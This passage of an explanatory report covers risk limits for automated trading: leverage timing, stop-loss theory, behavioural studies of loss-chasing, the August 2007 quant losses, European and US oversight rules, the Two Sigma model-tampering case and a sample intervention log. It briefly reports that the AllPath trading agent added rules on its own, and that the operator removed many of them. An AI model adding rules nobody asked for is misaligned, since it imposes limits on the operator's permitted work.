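The choice of model can also affect risk. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) had three models answer investor questionnaires. Without further instructions, GPT scored as moderately aggressive, Gemini as moderate and Llama as more conservative. All three changed their answers when the researchers assigned them a risk tolerance. An owner who switches models and leaves the instructions vague could therefore change the agent's risk without meaning to, although questionnaire answers may not match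 actual trades.

### Which of these effects are causal?

There is fairly good evidence that the first fleet's sliders affected how its agents behaved. Before the launch, DXRG replayed the same recorded situations with different slider settings, so differences between owners couldn't explain the changes in behaviour.

The DXAP results on leverage and liquidations are correlations in live records. An owner who sets the risk slider to 5 may also ask for high leverage in writing, in which case some of the effect attributed to the slider comes from the text. Consistent differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage, and these could include anything about the owner or the instructions that stayed the same. The comparison of exits is stronger evidence because it applies a different rule to the same positions, but it relies on a simulation.

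Owners' results are even harder to interpret. In the first fleet, owners who gave concrete instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who only asked the agent to pick winners. Of the 87 owners who never used the chat and relied on the sliders and strategy forms, 41% made a profit. Barton and colleagues point out that owners were not randomly assigned to these groups. Those who gave precise instructions may have known more about trading.

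DXAP treats only one of its results as clearly causal, and it involves a list that owners didn't control. The software showed each agent the three contracts with the largest recent gains. Agents chose the third-ranked contract 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't shown, although the two were in nearly identical market conditions. A platform can therefore influence what an agent buys without changing any of the owner's settings.

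A better model might not remove the need for these controls. In June 2026, DXRG replayed 416 recorded trading situations with three models, including Claude Fable 5, and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, although Claude Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much to run as qwen3.7-plus. But the test scored which trades the models chose, not whether a stronger model would reduce its leverage in a volatile market, which the DXAP agents most clearly failed to do.

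## What happens when operators change their risk limits after gains or losses?

An operator who starts with sensible risk settings can still lose money by changing them at the wrong times. Suppose the market returns +10%, −10%, +10% and −10% over four days. With constant leverage of 1, $1 ends at $0.98. If the operator raises leverage from 1 to 2 after each gain and returns it to 1 after each loss, $1 ends at $0.77, because the higher leverage applies on both losing days.

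Most of the loss comes from the timing of the leverage changes rather than from the extra leverage. The operator's leverage averages 1.5, and holding it constant at 1.5 would have left $0.96.

The same habit pays off when gains follow gains. After four gains in a row it gives $1.90, against $1.46 with constant leverage of 1. The table adds the opposite habit and a run of four losses:

| Leverage | Gain, loss, gain, loss | Four gains | Four losses |
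|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | $0.98 | $1.46 | $0.66 |
| 2 after a gain, 1 after a loss | $0.77 | $1.90 | $0.66 |
| 2 after a loss, 1 after a gain | $1.07 | $1.46 | $0.46 |

If each day is an independent coin flip between +10% and −10%, all three habits have the same expected result of $1, because earlier days don't help predict later ones. Changing leverage after gains or losses can raise the average return of such a bet only if returns follow a pattern and the operator's habit fits that pattern.

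### When stop-losses pay

A stop-loss on a whole strategy is an extreme version of cutting risk after a loss, since it takes leverage to zero. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, worked out when such a rule raises the average return. In their model, an investor moves everything into cash when the strategy's total return over a recent window falls below a threshold, and buys back in when its return in a single period is high enough. For example, the investor might sell after a 10% loss over three months and buy back in after the first month with a gain.

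Results with and without the rule differ only while the investor is in cash. The rule's effect on the average return, which Kaminski and Lo call the stopping premium, is therefore:

stopping premium = share of time in cash × (cash return − strategy's average return during that time)

If returns are independent, a recent loss doesn't predict another one, so the strategy's average return after a loss is the same as at any other time. Kaminski and Lo assume that the strategy beats cash on average, so in this case a rule that moves the investor to cash after losses always lowers the average return. If the strategy beats cash by 6 percentage points a year and the rule keeps the investor in cash 20% of the time, it lowers the average return by 1.2 percentage points a year.

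The rule lowers volatility, but holding some cash would lower it more for the same loss of return. If the strategy's volatility is 20%, the rule reduces it to about 18%. Keeping a fifth of the account in cash all the time would reduce it to 16% and lower the return by the same 1.2 points.

The rule can pay when returns trend. Kaminski and Lo use a standard model in which part of each return's deviation from the average carries over to the next period:

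return = μ + ρ × (previous return − μ) + random noise

Here μ is the average return, and ρ is positive if returns trend and negative if they tend to reverse. While the rule keeps the investor out, the previous return has usually been poor. Suppose it was one standard deviation (σ) below average. The next return should then be ρσ below average, so the investor avoids that shortfall but also gives up the strategy's usual advantage over cash, π. Kaminski and Lo show that, for positive ρ and reasonable thresholds, the approximate gain for each period in cash is at least:

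ρσ − π

The rule raises returns if ρ is at least π/σ, which is the strategy's Sharpe ratio (its average return above cash divided by its volatility). A strategy that beats cash by 0.5% a month with monthly volatility of 5% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.1. If ρ is 0.2, the rule adds at least 0.5% for each month in cash. If ρ is −0.2, the investor misses the rebound and loses roughly 1.5% for each month in cash.

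This makes stop-losses hardest to justify for strategies with the highest Sharpe ratios. A strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 has a monthly ratio of about 0.29, so more than a quarter of each month's deviation would have to carry over to the next month for this condition to guarantee a gain.

A stop-loss can also help if the market switches between good and bad periods. Suppose the strategy earns 1% a month in good periods and loses 2% a month in bad ones, while cash earns 0.2%. The stop-loss breaks even if about 27% of the months spent in cash are bad ones. But if the strategy earns more than cash even in bad periods, no stop-loss can raise the average return, however well it detects those periods.

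Kaminski and Lo tested many versions of a rule that moves from US share-index futures into Treasury note futures after a loss, using data from January 1993 to November 2011. Versions that reacted over days or weeks mostly reduced returns, while those that worked over a month or longer could increase them. One monthly version raised the return by 1.5%, lowered volatility by 5% and improved the Sharpe ratio by as much as 20%.

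These gains may not last. The period included two long falls in share prices, which suit slow stop-losses, and Treasury notes tended to rise when shares fell. The model also leaves out trading costs. Another study, by Lei and Li, found that stop-losses neither reduced nor increased investors' losses compared with keeping the shares, according to the abstract quoted in Humbert's *An Academic Paper on Stop-Losses* (2010). That result held even for shares with momentum, where stop-losses should in theory work best.

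DXRG's leveraged agents lost money on average even before fees, so they don't fit Kaminski and Lo's main assumption. When a strategy does worse than cash, simply being out of the market improves its returns. So the improvement from a 2% stop in that fleet doesn't justify putting the same stop on a profitable strategy.

### Winnings, open losses and closed losses

In this theory, an operator should change risk according to how returns behave, but people often respond to whether they are personally ahead or behind. The house-money effect is the tendency to take more risk with recent winnings, as if the money belonged to the casino. After losses, some studies find that people take more risk, while others find that they take less.

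*The Realization Effect* (Imas, 2016) reconciles the findings on losses by separating realised losses from those still open. People took less risk after a realised loss and more after an unrealised one. A trader who is $500 down on an open position can still hope to break even, but closing the position makes the loss final.

*Closing a mental account* (Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2020) repeated the experiment with 203 people. Each person could bet up to €2 on each of four rolls of a die. One number out of six paid seven times the stake, so the bet was favourable on average but usually lost. After the third roll, the researchers settled one group's gains and losses and left the other group's unsettled.

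People who had lost money bet 16 cents less on the last roll if the researchers had settled up with them beforehand. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and it was smaller than the 38 cents found in the original experiment. Settling did make people more cautious, but the researchers couldn't confirm that unsettled losses made them bolder. People who were ahead bet 22 cents less if they had been paid their winnings, a statistically significant difference. Those with unsettled winnings rarely bet more than they had won.

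The type of bet also mattered. In two further experiments with 304 people in total, Merkle and colleagues used bets with even odds, or with frequent small gains and occasional large losses, and found that whether results were open or settled made no significant difference to risk-taking. *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes* (2019) likewise found little difference when people mostly chose bets with rare large losses. Either way, they took more risk after gains and less after losses.

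A trader hoping that a small cryptocurrency will multiply in value is making a bet similar to the original die bet. A trader who collects small, steady profits at the risk of a rare large loss is making a different kind of bet, so they may be less tempted to chase open losses.

In a field experiment with 917 casino customers, Rüdisser, Flepp and Franck (2025) found that those who received free play at the entrance took significantly less risk. Free play may feel different from winnings, but the result is a reason to doubt that the house-money effect, in which people take more risk with money they have just gained, always holds.

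There is better evidence that professionals chase losses within a day. Coval and Shumway (2005), in *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?*, studied traders working for their own profit at the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange. After losing money in the morning, the traders regularly took above-average risk in the afternoon. They accepted worse prices to do so, buying above and selling below previous prices. Other traders seemed to recognise that these orders didn't reflect new information.

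Once a loss is final, people may become too cautious. *Fully Closed Individual Responses to Realized Gains and Losses* studied investors whose fund holdings were sold without their choosing. On average, they reinvested 83% of the money if the sale produced a gain, but only 40% if it produced a loss. Because the investors didn't choose when to sell, their own timing can't explain the gap.

An owner who behaved like this would raise an agent's limits while a position was losing, then cut them sharply after a stop-loss or liquidation closed it. Either change could be sensible for other reasons, but the owner's purchase price does not predict where the market will go next. All of these studies involved people placing their own bets or investing their own money, and someone who only sets limits for a system may feel its losses less.

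### Looking at results less often

Frequent checking can also make people take too little risk. People feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and they judge results over short periods, in which even a good strategy often loses. This combination is called myopic loss aversion.

*Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (Haigh and List, 2002) tested this question with 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 students. In each of nine rounds, participants could bet up to 100 units, with a one-in-three chance of winning 2.5 times the bet and a two-in-three chance of losing it. A unit was worth 4 cents to the floor workers and 1 cent to the students. In half the sessions, participants bet and saw the result every round. In the others, they chose one bet for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result.

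| Average bet | Results every round | Results every three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Floor traders | 45 | 75 |
| Students | 51 | 63 |

Professionals were more affected than students by how often they saw results, though the researchers had expected the opposite. The professionals included clerks and exchange staff, whose bets didn't differ measurably from the traders'. When participants later bet their own winnings, the professionals risked about 60% of them with infrequent results and less than 40% with frequent ones.

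Combining rounds can make a bet acceptable to someone who feels a loss 1.4 times as strongly as an equal gain. For this person, a single one-unit bet has a value of (2.5 − 2 × 1.4)/3 = −0.1, so they turn it down. Over three rounds combined, the chance of ending behind falls from 67% to about 30%, and the value, calculated the same way, rises to about +0.14, so they accept.

However, the people who saw fewer results also had fewer chances to change their bets, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two made them bolder.

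Foreign-exchange traders showed a similar pattern in a later experiment by Larson, List and Metcalfe. For about two months in 2016, the researchers used a new trading program to vary how often the traders received price information, without telling them about the study. Chief Investment Officer's *How Short-Term Noise Affects Risk Taking* reports that traders who received infrequent information invested 33% more in risky assets and made 53% higher profits. Over such a short period, market conditions could have influenced the difference in profits.

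In *Myopic Loss Aversion and Investment Decisions*, Iqbal, Islam and colleagues found the same tendency among private investors in laboratory markets, then compared it with the participants' real share trading over two years. Their behaviour in the laboratory helped to predict their real trades but didn't fully account for them.

Operators can review profits once a month and still monitor their systems, because software can check for faults every few seconds. Taking more risk is an improvement only if the strategy makes money on average, as the bets in Haigh and List's experiment did.

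### Cutting positions in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds (private investment funds that often borrow and sell short) suffered losses that were almost impossible according to their models. Nearly all of these funds used quantitative models to choose shares. Most were market-neutral, meaning that they held shares they expected to do well and sold short about the same value of others, so that general market moves would largely cancel out.

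Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it bought US shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. They assumed 8:1 leverage, so $100 million of capital supported $400 million of shares held and $400 million sold short.

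The simulated fund gained 2.01% on Monday, then lost 4.64% on Tuesday, 11.33% on Wednesday and 11.43% on Thursday. On Friday it gained 23.67%. What a real fund would have had left depended on when it cut its positions. The following figures apply these returns to a fund that began the week with $100 million, ignoring trading costs:

| The fund's choice | Capital on Friday evening |
|---|---|
| Keeps the same $800 million of positions all week | $98.3 million |
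| Closes everything on Tuesday evening | $97.3 million |
| Adjusts its positions daily to keep leverage at 8:1 | $94.5 million |
| Halves its leverage on Wednesday evening | $91.0 million |
| Halves its leverage on Thursday evening | $85.4 million |
| Closes everything on Thursday evening | $76.4 million |

Closing positions early would have worked almost as well as holding them throughout. The worst choice was to hold through all three losing days and sell before Friday's rebound. Even a fund that only kept its leverage constant did worse than one that left its positions alone, because it had to sell after each loss and had less invested when the rebound came.

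Khandani and Lo think the trouble began when at least one large fund quickly sold a similar portfolio, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Its sales moved prices against every fund with the same positions. Those funds then cut their own risk. Khandani and Lo call this "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous", because so many funds did it at once that they caused further losses on Thursday. By mid-August, some leading funds had lost between 5% and 30% for the month, according to press reports.

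Khandani and Lo describe their first account as tentative and based on indirect evidence. In a follow-up using transaction data, Khandani and Lo (2011) traced the selling to two episodes, a short one on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, and concluded that market makers temporarily withdrew capital starting on 8 August. As in the Flash Crash, firms that would normally have absorbed the selling were protecting themselves.

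The funds had probably made themselves more fragile by raising leverage in earlier years. The simulated strategy's average daily return before leverage fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007 as more money competed for the same trades. A fund would have needed leverage of almost 9:1 in 2007 to match what 2:1 had earned in 1998. The 9:1 figure is a calculation, not a record of the leverage funds used, but it illustrates how disappointing profits can also lead operators to raise their limits.

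Past data would have given little warning. The same simulated strategy was barely affected in August 1998, when Russia's default led to enormous losses at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. A fund that had set its limits by testing them against that crisis would have concluded that it was safe.

### When a fund can't afford to wait

On Thursday evening nobody could be sure that prices would rebound, although the rebound makes cutting risk look foolish in hindsight. A fund that had kept its $800 million of positions had about $75 million of capital left, so its leverage had risen to 10.7:1. Suppose that after another bad day its lenders would have seized the positions and left it with nothing. Holding on would have gained about $24 million if prices rebounded and lost the remaining $75 million if they didn't. The fund would have needed to be about 76% sure of a rebound to break even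 on average.

Many funds may have had no choice but to close positions. Khandani and Lo note that some would otherwise have broken leverage limits set by their prime brokers, the banks that lend to hedge funds. If the limit in this example were 10:1, the fund would have to close about $54 million of positions, regardless of what it expected to happen on Friday. Only funds with "the fortitude (and the credit lines)" could keep their positions.

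Kaminski and Lo's formula doesn't capture the danger of losing all one's capital, because it compares average returns and assumes that the investor can always invest again. A fund with no capital left can't benefit from the next good year. Cutting risk can therefore be right even when it lowers the average return, provided that further losses really threaten the fund's survival, which isn't the case for an account without leverage that is down 7%.

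The cause of the losses also matters, because prices will probably recover if the losses come from another fund's forced selling and that selling ends, but they won't if the strategy has stopped working. In 2007, the broad US market rose on both Tuesday and Wednesday while similar quantitative funds lost heavily. A manager could have suspected forced selling from that, but could hardly have known how much more selling was to come.

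### Drawdown rules and cooling-off periods

An operator can avoid having to decide on risk limits during a crisis by writing a drawdown rule, which cuts risk automatically when the account has fallen a set amount from its peak. The rule reduces further losses but also slows any recovery. Suppose an account falls from $10,000 to $9,000 and a rule halves all positions at that 10% drawdown. If the market then regains its losses, the account recovers to $9,500 instead of $10,000. If the market falls another 20%, the account drops to $8,100 instead of $7,200.

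Stop-loss thresholds shouldn't be too tight. *Using Trailing Stop-Loss Rules to Reduce Risk* (Auckland Centre for Financial Research) describes tests of rules that sell after a fall from a recent high. Rules with thresholds of 10% to 20% had significantly lower downside risk than their benchmark, even after trading costs. Tight thresholds led to much more trading, mostly in falling markets, when trading is expensive. Prices can also jump past a threshold overnight. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reports that a study by Arratia and Dorador allowed for such gaps and still found that stop-losses can help reduce negative returns. Advisor Perspectives also warns that an exit may come right before the rebound.

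A drawdown rule also needs a condition for re-entry. Kaminski and Lo included a fixed one because investors who have lost money on a strategy are often reluctant to return to it, just as they are reluctant to leave while losses are growing. The reluctance to return can be large, as it was for the investors who reinvested only 40% after a loss. In Kaminski and Lo's tests, the exit threshold affected results more than the re-entry threshold, so having some condition for re-entry probably matters more than getting it exactly right.

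A cooling-off period, which delays a change to a risk limit, makes most sense for increases. Suppose an operator with $10,000 wants to raise leverage from 1 to 2 after a good week, and the investment is expected to earn 8% a year above the cost of borrowing. Waiting one trading day costs about $3 in expected profit. If the market falls 10%, the extra leverage costs $1,000. The delay pays for itself if it prevents one such loss in about 300 requests.

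Reductions in risk limits should take effect at once, because a day's delay during a crash could cost far more than $3. The owner also shouldn't be able to switch off the waiting period for increases immediately, or they will do so when they most want to take more risk. At a firm, a second person could approve urgent increases.

The evidence for cooling-off periods is indirect, because none of these studies tested a waiting period on people who set limits for trading systems. Coval and Shumway's traders took more risk within hours of a loss, so a delay until the next day would have blocked that kind of increase. But in Haigh and List's experiment, people who had to commit to a bet for three rounds bet more, so an operator who knows that every increase will take a day might ask for a higher limit at the start.

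Even a good rule can force a sale at a bad time if leverage is too high. With a 10% drawdown rule, Khandani and Lo's simulated fund would have hit the limit on Wednesday. If it had closed all its positions that evening, it would have finished the week with about $86 million. At leverage of 2:1 instead of 8:1, its largest drawdown would have been 6.7%, so it would never have hit the limit and would have finished with about $99 million.

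## What must be recorded and checked about the people in charge?

An operator who raises risk limits after losses may not notice the habit, and nobody else can spot it without a record of each change and the account's results at the time. The law requires trading firms to keep part of this record. Private owners of trading agents have no such duty under these rules, so their records depend on what their platform stores.

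### Stopping and restarting under European rules

The main European standard is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. It applies to investment firms that trade with algorithms, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU.

A firm can't avoid these rules by adding a human approval step. According to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, trading is algorithmic if a computer sets any part of an order, such as its timing, price or size, even if a trader authorises the order before it goes out.

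RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. They must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Suppose a firm has 4,000 orders outstanding from 20 algorithms, and one faulty algorithm placed 200 of them. If each order is labelled with its algorithm, the firm can cancel only those 200. Otherwise it has to cancel all 4,000, including orders meant to reduce risk.

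Compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill switch or be able to reach someone who does. The firm also needs a written policy for using the switch and a plan for managing outstanding orders and positions. It must test these arrangements every year.

While a firm is sending orders, the trader in charge of the algorithm must monitor them in real time, and so must a risk control function that doesn't report to that trader. ESMA says the head of the trading desk isn't independent enough for the risk control role. An IT department doesn't qualify either, because it lacks the power and tools to challenge a trader.

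The monitoring software must produce an alert within five seconds of the event. People must then act "as soon as possible", with no fixed deadline. At Citigroup, 284 alerts appeared within six seconds and nobody acted on them, so a useful record must show both when the alert appeared and when someone responded.

RTS 6 also requires firms to count how often a strategy has repeated its executions. After a set number, the software must disable the system until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

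### Releasing a blocked order

RTS 6 allows a firm to send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the request, and a designated person must authorise it.

Suppose a firm blocks orders above $5 million and a client wants to sell $7 million of shares. The trader asks for an exception, a risk manager checks the size against the client's instructions, and the designated person releases that one order. The limit for every other order stays at $5 million.

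ESMA adds that a trader may not get around a hard block by splitting the order in two or override it with a colleague's consent.

ESMA recommends that traders have to do something active to dismiss a soft block's warning, such as re-entering the order's details. This would stop some careless clicks, but it might not have stopped Citigroup's trader, who thought the wrong number was right and could have typed it into the same box twice. ESMA also suggests that repeated soft blocks should alert the monitoring staff, which doesn't depend on the trader noticing anything.

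The briefing followed a 2024 joint review that European regulators began because of the 2022 crash in Nordic share prices. It shows what supervisors now expect, though it isn't binding and doesn't change RTS 6. For example, they expect firms to count how often each control is triggered and use the figures to judge whether its limit is still suitable.

### Records of changes

RTS 6 requires firms to record when each material change to trading software was made, who made it, who approved it and what the change was. ESMA's list of changes that may call for new tests includes new risk thresholds, alert triggers and kill-switch logic, as well as retraining a machine-learning model.

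ESMA also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If an operator raises a $2,000 cap by 5% ten times, the cap ends at about $3,260, which is 63% higher. A rule that requires approval only for changes above 10% would not apply to any of these increases. The software should compare each new value with the last approved value, so that the second increase would need approval.

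The required record of a change leaves out why the person made it, what they could see at the time and how it turned out. A firm can therefore comply without being able to tell whether its operators make good decisions.

### Who may change a limit in the United States

The American equivalent for risk limits is Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), which the SEC first enforced against Knight Capital. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system to set credit or capital limits in advance and reject orders that would exceed them. Brokers must have "direct and exclusive control" of these measures.

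Only the broker may adjust a customer's credit limit during the day, according to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). Even a sister company can't do it. The broker should also be prepared to show why it chose a particular limit, how the limit restricts possible losses, and how it checks that the limit is still appropriate. It must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

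Temporary increases in a customer's limit are easy to forget. If a broker raises a limit from $10 million to $15 million for one trade and never lowers it, a failure in the customer's software a month later can do $5 million more damage. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA (the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body), calls for firms to document the reason for each adjustment and to make sure that temporary limits return to their earlier values.

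FINRA's latest oversight report found that some firms still set unreasonable limits or fail to document why their limits are reasonable, according to FindKnowDo's summary, *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*. eCFR's *Rules Relating to Over-the-Counter Markets* shows that the rule was still in the federal code in July 2026.

Rule 15c3-5 doesn't cover futures, and it constrains the broker rather than the customer. A private customer who doubles an agent's cap from $500 to $1,000 per order doesn't have to give anyone a reason, as long as the orders stay within the broker's limits.

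### What the FCA found at ten firms

The British regulator's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (FCA, August 2025) assessed how well ten principal trading firms complied with RTS 6. The firms, which trade with their own money, ranged from small to large. The review drew on their self-assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings.

All ten firms had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. The weaknesses were more often in the records of who was responsible for what. Most firms had a complete inventory of their algorithms, but some inventories didn't name the people approved to operate each one. In some cases, ownership of the controls that check orders and trades was also unclear and unrecorded.

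Gaps in the record of who is in charge would matter most in an emergency. If an algorithm starts losing $50,000 a minute and staff spend ten minutes finding out who is authorized to stop it, the delay costs the firm $500,000. Without a list of approved operators, a firm also can't check automatically whether the person who changed a setting had permission.

Some firms did much better, either having a senior manager approve every change, however small, or checking for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. This check matters because a firm that reviews only material changes relies on staff to label them correctly.

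The FCA doesn't say how many firms had each weakness, and ten firms are too few to estimate how common such problems are across the industry. The review describes the firms' paperwork and controls, not how their operators behaved in actual incidents.

### Fourteen altered models at Two Sigma

At Two Sigma, an American investment manager, unauthorised changes to trading models went undetected for almost two years. In January 2025 the SEC ordered the firm to pay $90 million in penalties. According to the order, employees knew by March 2019 that people could change settings in some models without proper controls, but the firm didn't fix this until August 2023.

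From November 2021, a modeller at Two Sigma altered settings in 14 models without permission, which led the firm to make trades it otherwise wouldn't have made. Some funds and client accounts earned over $400 million more as a result, while others earned about $165 million less. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In September 2025 the SEC brought civil charges against the modeller, Jian Wu (SEC, *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025), and prosecutors brought criminal charges the same day. The Department of Justice (2025) notes that the indictment contains only allegations. Foley's *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) reported that month that prosecutors considered Wu a fugitive.

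The alleged motive was pay. A new model is valuable to a firm if it makes good forecasts that the firm's other models don't. Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm* reports that Wu allegedly changed his models to imitate the firm's successful ones while appearing to deliver separate returns, which earned him an extra $23 million.

Someone who looked only at total profits would have had little reason to worry, because the gains exceeded the losses by more than $235 million. Checking each fund's returns separately would have been better, but returns vary for many reasons. The most direct check is to have software compare each model's current settings every night with the last approved version and report any difference. That would probably have revealed the first unauthorised change within a day, as long as the modeller couldn't also edit the approved version.

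According to the indictment, Wu made further changes after the firm discovered the scheme, to hide what he had done. People therefore shouldn't be able to edit the logs that record their own actions.

A common way to protect the log is to give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone alters entry 50, its code changes and no longer matches the one used in entry 51. A person with full access could recalculate all the later codes, so the firm should also send the latest code to someone outside the trading team every day. The codes can't reveal a change that nobody logged, so the nightly comparison is still necessary.

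### What an intervention log should contain

A usable log needs more than the law requires, but each entry can be short. This one records a private owner raising the cap on orders:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Who acted | The account's owner, logged in with a security key; no second approver |
| When | Requested at 09:40:05, in force at 09:40:07 |
| What the screen showed | Saved copy of the page: account down $300 the day before, no warnings |
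| Old and new setting | Cap per order: $2,000 → $3,000 |
| Stated reason | "Win back yesterday's loss" |
| Did it take effect? | Yes, the trading software reports a cap of $3,000 |
| Shadow result | Added later: −$90 |

A name in the log is only as reliable as the login behind it. AllPath lets its operator approve proposals through links in notifications, so anyone who gets hold of a link could act in the operator's name. Zhang limits this risk by making each link work only once, for a single decision, and expire after 24 hours.

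The software has to save what the screen showed when the operator made a decision, because the same page may look different later. AllPath, for example, freezes its comparison of the old and new rules once the operator has decided on a proposal. Without the frozen copy, a reviewer might blame the operator for ignoring a price that wasn't on the screen at the time.

Recording the old setting also helps catch accidental reversals. Before AllPath's release, a review found that approving an outdated proposal could have silently undone a stop-loss the operator had already tightened.

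Each trade should also point to the settings in force when the system made it. Barton and colleagues link every trade to the versions of the prompt and the owner's settings that the agent used on that turn. Suppose an owner has the risk slider at 5 in June, suffers a liquidation and moves the slider to 1 in July. A database that stores only current settings would attribute the liquidation to the most cautious setting.

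Accurate clocks matter for the same reason. DXRG retracted an apparent trading advantage because it came from a timestamp error. In an intervention log, if the clock that timestamps alerts runs two minutes fast, an operator who sold just after an alert could appear to have sold before it.

The operator should state the reason for intervening before knowing the result. A free-text reason is more informative than a menu choice, but people in a hurry may write "routine" every time. A short menu with a few words of explanation is probably the best compromise. An operator using a kill switch should be allowed to give the reason afterwards.

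The software or someone other than the operator should fill in the last two fields, because the operator may believe that an order was cancelled when it had already filled. The shadow result can't be recorded until the shadow run ends.

### A month of interventions

This log covers 20 trading days for an invented private account of $20,000. The system sent 60 orders, and the same owner took every action. A warning holds any order worth more than 5% of the account until the owner answers, while an alert reports a problem without holding any orders.

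| Day and time | What the screen showed | Action | Reason | Took effect? | Shadow result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 10:06 | Alert at 10:00: position down 4% | Sold the position | "Looks bad" | Yes | −$120 |
| 5, 11:31 | Warning at 11:30: large order | Dismissed the warning | "Routine" | Yes | +$20 |
| 6, 09:40 | Account down $300 the day before | Order cap $2,000 → $3,000 | "Win back yesterday's loss" | Yes | −$90 |
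| 8, 09:50 | Account down $150 the day before | Stop-loss 5% → 8% | "Stop too tight" | Yes | −$60 |
| 9, 14:01 | Warning at 14:00: large order | Dismissed the warning | "Routine" | Yes | −$30 |
| 10, 13:45 | Alert at 13:00: price feed frozen | Paused the strategy | "Prices are wrong" | Yes, but stop-losses also went off | +$350 |
| 11, 11:30 | Price feed working | Resumed the strategy | "Feed repaired" | Yes | Counted under day 10 |
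| 12, 09:35 | Account up $80 the day before | Order cap $3,000 → $2,000 | "Orders too large" | Yes | −$10 |
| 14, 15:32 | Alert at 15:20: position down 4% | Left it alone | "No bad news" | No change made | None |
| 15, 10:12 | Warning at 10:11: large order | Cancelled the order | "Too much in one stock" | Yes | +$25 |
| 17, 09:45 | Account up $200 the day before | Order cap $2,000 → $2,500 | "Going well" | Yes | Not yet known |
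| 18, 13:20 | Buy order waiting | Tried to cancel it | "Rally looks finished" | No, already filled | $0 |

The entry for day 14 matters even though nothing changed. If the log contained only actions, a reviewer couldn't tell whether an owner had considered an alert and decided to wait or had never seen it.

Adding up the shadow results may not give the total effect of the interventions, because the higher order cap and the wider stop-loss were in force at the same time and could have affected the same trades. Running a single copy from day 1 without any interventions would give that total.

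### Six indicators

Six indicators summarise the log:

| Indicator | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Orders the owner reversed or tried to reverse ÷ orders the system sent | 2 ÷ 60 = 3.3% |
| Response time | Time of the owner's decision − time of the alert | 6, 12 and 45 minutes; median 12 |
| Share of warnings dismissed | Warnings dismissed ÷ warnings shown | 2 ÷ 3 = 67% |
| Share of changes later reversed | Changes reversed within ten trading days ÷ changes at least ten trading days old | 1 ÷ 2 = 50% |
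| Limit increases after losses | Increases made the day after a loss ÷ all increases | 2 ÷ 3 = 67% |
| Time without monitoring | Market hours with open positions but no working monitoring ÷ market hours with open positions | 5 ÷ 130 = 3.8% |

Dismissing a warning is also an override, but it has its own indicator here because only three orders produced warnings. The override rate counts the sale on day 3 and the failed attempt on day 18. The choice of denominator can change the rate a lot. Those two overrides are 3% of all 60 orders, but if the owner looked at only 15 orders, they are 13% of those.

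The slowest response time is often more important than the median. The 45-minute delay came during the most serious problem of the month, a frozen price feed. Unanswered alerts should stay in the calculation, recorded as "longer than" the time elapsed so far. Leaving them out would make an owner who ignores half the alerts look quick.

The reversal rate counts only changes made at least ten days ago, so that there has been time to reverse them. By day 20, it includes the day 6 change to the order cap, which the owner lowered again on day 12, and the day 8 change to the stop-loss. It excludes the pause, which was meant to be temporary. An owner may raise a limit for a good reason and lower it when that reason no longer applies, so a reversal doesn't necessarily mean the original decision was bad.

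Counting decisions is also better than counting rules. AllPath's operator removed 58% of the rules that the agent had added automatically, but several of those removals came from a single decision. The operator also had little time to remove rules added shortly before the trial ended.

The number of limit increases that follow losses should be compared with the number expected by chance. The wider stop-loss counts as an increase because it allows a larger loss on each position. Two of the owner's three increases came the day after a loss, but 8 of the 20 days followed a loss, so a randomly timed increase would have a 40% chance of doing so. The chance of at least two out of three would then be about 35%, which is far too high to conclude from the timing that the owner chases losses. The words "Win back yesterday's loss" are better evidence of loss-chasing, at least for that one increase.

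Monitoring stopped at 13:00 on day 10, when the price feed froze, and restarted at 11:30 on day 11, when the owner resumed the strategy. The gap covered three market hours on the first day and two on the second. Pausing the strategy prevented orders at false prices but left existing positions without a stop-loss.

The owner's log entries can't reveal every gap in monitoring. AllPath's strategies went unmonitored for days without anyone doing anything, so there would have been nothing to log. The software has to record regularly which positions it is checking, and a separate program has to count the periods without a record.

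### How many observations are enough?

Three warnings provide very little evidence of how often an owner dismisses warnings. If the owner dismissed two of them, the long-run dismissal rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points takes roughly 100 warnings, or almost three years' worth at three a month. By then the owner, the agent and the warnings may all have changed.

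A platform with many customers could learn more by pooling their logs, but only about customers in general. Even a firm can fairly compare operators only if they faced similar alerts on the same days, because someone who works during a crash will probably dismiss more warnings.

With so few cases, reading the entries is more useful than ranking people by their scores. One 45-minute response to a frozen price feed is a good reason to make that alert louder, whatever the average response time is.

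### Gaming the indicators

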